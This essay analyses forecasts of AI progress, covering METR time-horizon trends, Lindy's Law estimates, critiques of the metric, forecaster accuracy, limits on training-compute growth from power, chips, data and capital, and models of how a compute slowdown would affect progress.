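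### Guessing a trend's remaining life from its age

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who knows only how long the trend has lasted, he suggests Lindy's Law, the rule that it will probably continue for about that long again.

Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime. A trend of age A will last to a total age of at least T only if the part already over is no more than A/T of the whole, and the chance of that is A/T. Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The chance of its lasting beyond nine years is 7/9, and the chance of its ending within two more is

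1 - 7/9 = 2/9, or 22 percent

The median comes from setting 7/T equal to one half. T is then 14, which leaves seven more years.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend began with the bend in early 2024, it was about 2.3 years old in May 2026. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/4.3, or 47 percent, and its median remaining life is 2.3 years. Alexander states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape, which favors the later date if the bend was real. Becker doubted the bend was real, partly because there were only about 20 data points.

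The 22 percent covers any change in the trend's shape, including an acceleration like the one in 2024, so it is not the chance that progress will stall. The calculation also assumes that people encounter a trend at a random moment in its life, although they tend to notice one after a spectacular run. It leaves out everything known about causes, including limits on computing power. Moore based his best forecast of a slowdown on that kind of knowledge.

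Two more years at the current pace would lengthen time horizons greatly. A 27-hour horizon growing tenfold a year would reach 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. He says they should either model the causes of progress or accept the Lindy estimate. But someone who claims that AI will reach that level also has to explain where the level lies on the graph.

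### What the vertical axis measures

Whether a trend looks straight can depend on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate difficulty separately from human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but increased steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's graph.

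Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. When they plotted their own estimates of ability, rescaled to match METR's, the two sets of points almost coincided. METR's graph therefore ranks and spaces the models well, even where its values in minutes are misleading. They are concerned that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length for tasks beyond about 30 hours, so a future jump or stall in horizons could come from the tasks rather than the models.

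METR needs tasks that a program can score, and AI companies need the same kind for reinforcement learning. Becker suspects that the test has therefore come to resemble the training, and that the measured gains, though real, cover a shrinking share of useful work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

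Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, Becker's assumption of similar slopes is wrong. But four months is a short period, and Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on a different index instead of using METR's measurements.

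Even if the line could be forecast perfectly, its practical meaning would be unclear. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI, points out that nobody knows which level on such a graph corresponds to a dangerous ability. METR (2026) has trouble interpreting long horizons even for ordinary work, because its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. It does not know whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback. A system that could do everything people can might have no finite horizon, in which case the line would eventually have to curve upward.

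### How forecasters fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

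Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one that September. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra also said in early 2026 that she had underestimated AI progress.

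Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicted AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of its authors found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by this point, and Todd thinks they were right.

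These misses are correlated, because a single speedup in progress around 2024 made many cautious forecasts look bad at once. Todd blames his own errors partly on not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

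## Whether the growth of AI training compute will end

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, but not why they improve. One main cause is growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts can count the chips, electricity and money behind this growth. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it doubles every 5.2 months.

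An older Epoch AI analysis, which starts in 2018, splits the growth in training compute into three parts. Each year companies used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and bought chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a log scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter. The three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 Epoch measured directly, because data on one or more of the factors is missing for many models.

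Evidence about the most recent models is limited because companies now disclose little about them. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

### Why steady progress takes exponential compute

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law, a formula for how a language model improves as its developers add resources. They measured its loss, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that loss falls as a power of training compute C:

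loss = k / C^0.05

Here k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022. They added a floor to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly. They also showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. For a given amount of compute, the best balance was about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each of the model's adjustable numbers. In their formula, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor. If compute grows fivefold a year, that part of the loss shrinks by about 22 percent a year. If compute instead grew by a constant amount each year, the yearly percentage reduction would get smaller over time.

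Both papers describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on running models for longer on each answer, and neither formula covers these. A lower loss also does not show which tasks a model can do.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) looked for a direct link between compute and time horizons by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, horizons rose in a fairly straight line on a log-log plot, flattening a little at the top. One possible reason for the flattening is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. Correcting for this improved the fit, but two families are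 not much evidence.

### What Epoch expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether it was technically possible for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The table gives the largest training run each limit would allow.

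| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computation | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

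The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The last row is included because each training step has to finish before the next one starts, however many chips the model runs on.

Grok 4 was on schedule, since fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 gives 5 × 10^26 by July 2025. The remaining factor of 400 would take another 4.3 years at that rate, until late 2029. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again judged that growth could continue through 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons it might not.

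### Power, chips, data and building time

Epoch expected power to be the first limit on the growth of training compute, but it has not yet slowed that growth. Epoch calculated that the 2030 training run would need about 6 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. The largest AI data centers are now approaching one gigawatt, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Six gigawatts is 2.6 doublings away, so at that pace the largest data center would reach it in early 2029.

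Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest site now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be a doubling time of about 11 months. Companies could make up the difference by spreading a training run over several sites, and some may have plans that Epoch hasn't found.

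Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading companies have outpaced chip supply partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

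Memory may be a tighter constraint than processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly enough. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that this memory rose from 52 percent of the chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) described it as becoming a binding constraint, and noted that Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the broader class that includes high-bandwidth memory. Training also competes for chips with running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Still, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

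Data is the hardest limit to estimate. By the 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion words of unique text, or roughly 650 trillion tokens, much of it low quality. A run that size would therefore have to reuse text or add images, video or AI-written text. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around when compute growth slows, between 2027 and 2029. Reinforcement learning needs less text because the model learns from its own attempts, but someone has to supply problems and a way to score the answers. Becker points out that this is too expensive to do for every kind of task.

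Building also takes time. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and the 2024 study allowed three to five years for a rapid expansion of the power supply. Companies can't keep lengthening their training runs either, because a very long run finishes with outdated chips and algorithms, and a competitor who started later can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. If the current trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If they stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

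### Money, by Moore's method

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Microsoft had just cut its forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity, not a shortage of cash.

Cash is getting tighter, though. In June, Epoch projected that investment by these four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing, and so far lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of that debt. Investors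 also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, charging 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent.

Moore's crossing of chip revenue with world output works here too. If spending grows by a factor of g a year and the economy by a factor of e, the time until spending reaches a given share of the economy is

years = ln(target share / present share) / ln(g / e)

Epoch expected worldwide AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output, and estimated that the largest companies' investment was growing about 70 percent a year. Suppose worldwide investment grows at that rate from 1 percent of output at the end of 2026, while the world economy grows 5 percent a year, including inflation. Investment's share of output then grows by a factor of 1.62 each year (g / e) and reaches 5 percent after 3.3 years.

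The cost of the largest training run is less certain. If Grok 4 was trained on H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, training took about 350 million chip-hours, which cost $700 million at $2 an hour. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025 and is assumed in the table to grow 5 percent a year as well.

| Share of the economy | AI investment, world | Largest training run, United States |
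|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2026 | 2030 |
| 5 percent | early 2030 | early 2032 |
| 10 percent | late 2031 | mid-2032 |
| 100 percent | 2036 | 2034 |

Doubling or halving the cost of Grok 4 would shift the dates in the last column by only seven months. The growth rate matters far more. A single training run that used 1 percent of American output in 2030 would cost about $400 billion, so growth in training costs probably has to slow by the early 2030s, and it could easily slow sooner, as growth in chip revenue did.

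The calculation assumes that the economy keeps growing at its usual pace, so someone who expects AI to speed up growth dramatically has no reason to accept the dates in the table. Epoch argues that once the leading companies have taken most of the world's chips, fourfold annual compute growth would require investment to more than double every year. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, investment would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

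Epoch does not expect progress to stop abruptly when spending levels off. A constant budget still buys more and better chips every year.

### The wall of 2024

In late 2024, many people thought pre-training had already reached its limit. In November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an AI conference that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because computing power was growing but the supply of data was not, since there was only one internet. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A scaling law could have held exactly throughout this period, since under such a law each multiplication of compute brings only a modest gain.

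By then OpenAI was also putting compute into reasoning models. Epoch's index of AI ability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. Overall progress sped up while progress from one method slowed, which fits a new S-curve taking over from an old one.

The gain could also be temporary. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of a training budget, a company can expand it 99-fold, until it equals pre-training, while slightly less than doubling the total. Expanding it another tenfold would multiply the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that predicted a return to seven-month doublings, argues from this limit that the reasoning boom gave AI about two years of ordinary progress at almost no extra cost. *Slowdown After 2028* adds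 the possibility that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities a model already gained in pre-training, which would leave it less to add later.

Time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, so the boom has lasted at least two years. That favors the view that reasoning started a new S-curve, but a one-time gain would produce the same trend until companies had used it up.

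### What a slowdown would do

The effect of slower compute growth depends on where better algorithms come from. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a doubling time of 131 days for time horizons. He attributes 46 percent of their growth to better algorithms, a share taken from Whitfill and colleagues, and the other 54 percent to compute. If compute takes twice as long to double while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, horizons grow at 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73 of their former pace, and their doubling time rises to 131/0.73, or about 180 days. If compute stops growing, the doubling time rises to 131/0.46, or about 285 days.

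Tadepalli allows the share from algorithms to range from 31 to 71 percent, which would put the doubling time without compute growth between 185 and 423 days. Even at the slowest of these rates, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

Whitfill and colleagues think algorithmic progress would slow down too if compute growth slowed. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. A steady rate of progress therefore requires exponentially more compute for experiments. In their model, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute.

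| Compute growth | Doubling time if algorithms keep their pace | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| continues | 131 days | 131 days |
| halves | 180 days | 262 days |
| stops | 285 days | keeps getting longer |

They applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The old seven-month trend put a time horizon of one month in 2029, but the model put it in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years.

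The slowdown model leaves out AI systems that do research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. Becker, a co-author of the slowdown model, has since written that AI labor could outweigh the loss of compute, and that some algorithmic progress may not depend on compute at all.

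Tadepalli asks whether such research could keep accelerating with no new chips and no new human researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of total research effort would have to more than double AI's efficiency. His central estimate is that efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.1, which is barely enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns that this figure is not a probability.

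His model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments need, and those experiments are the bottleneck in the slowdown model. Automated researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, so his model can't show that Whitfill and colleagues are wrong.

The timing of a compute slowdown could matter more than either model. Becker now thinks AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown takes effect. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings beyond the 27-hour horizon of November 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month of work around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins.
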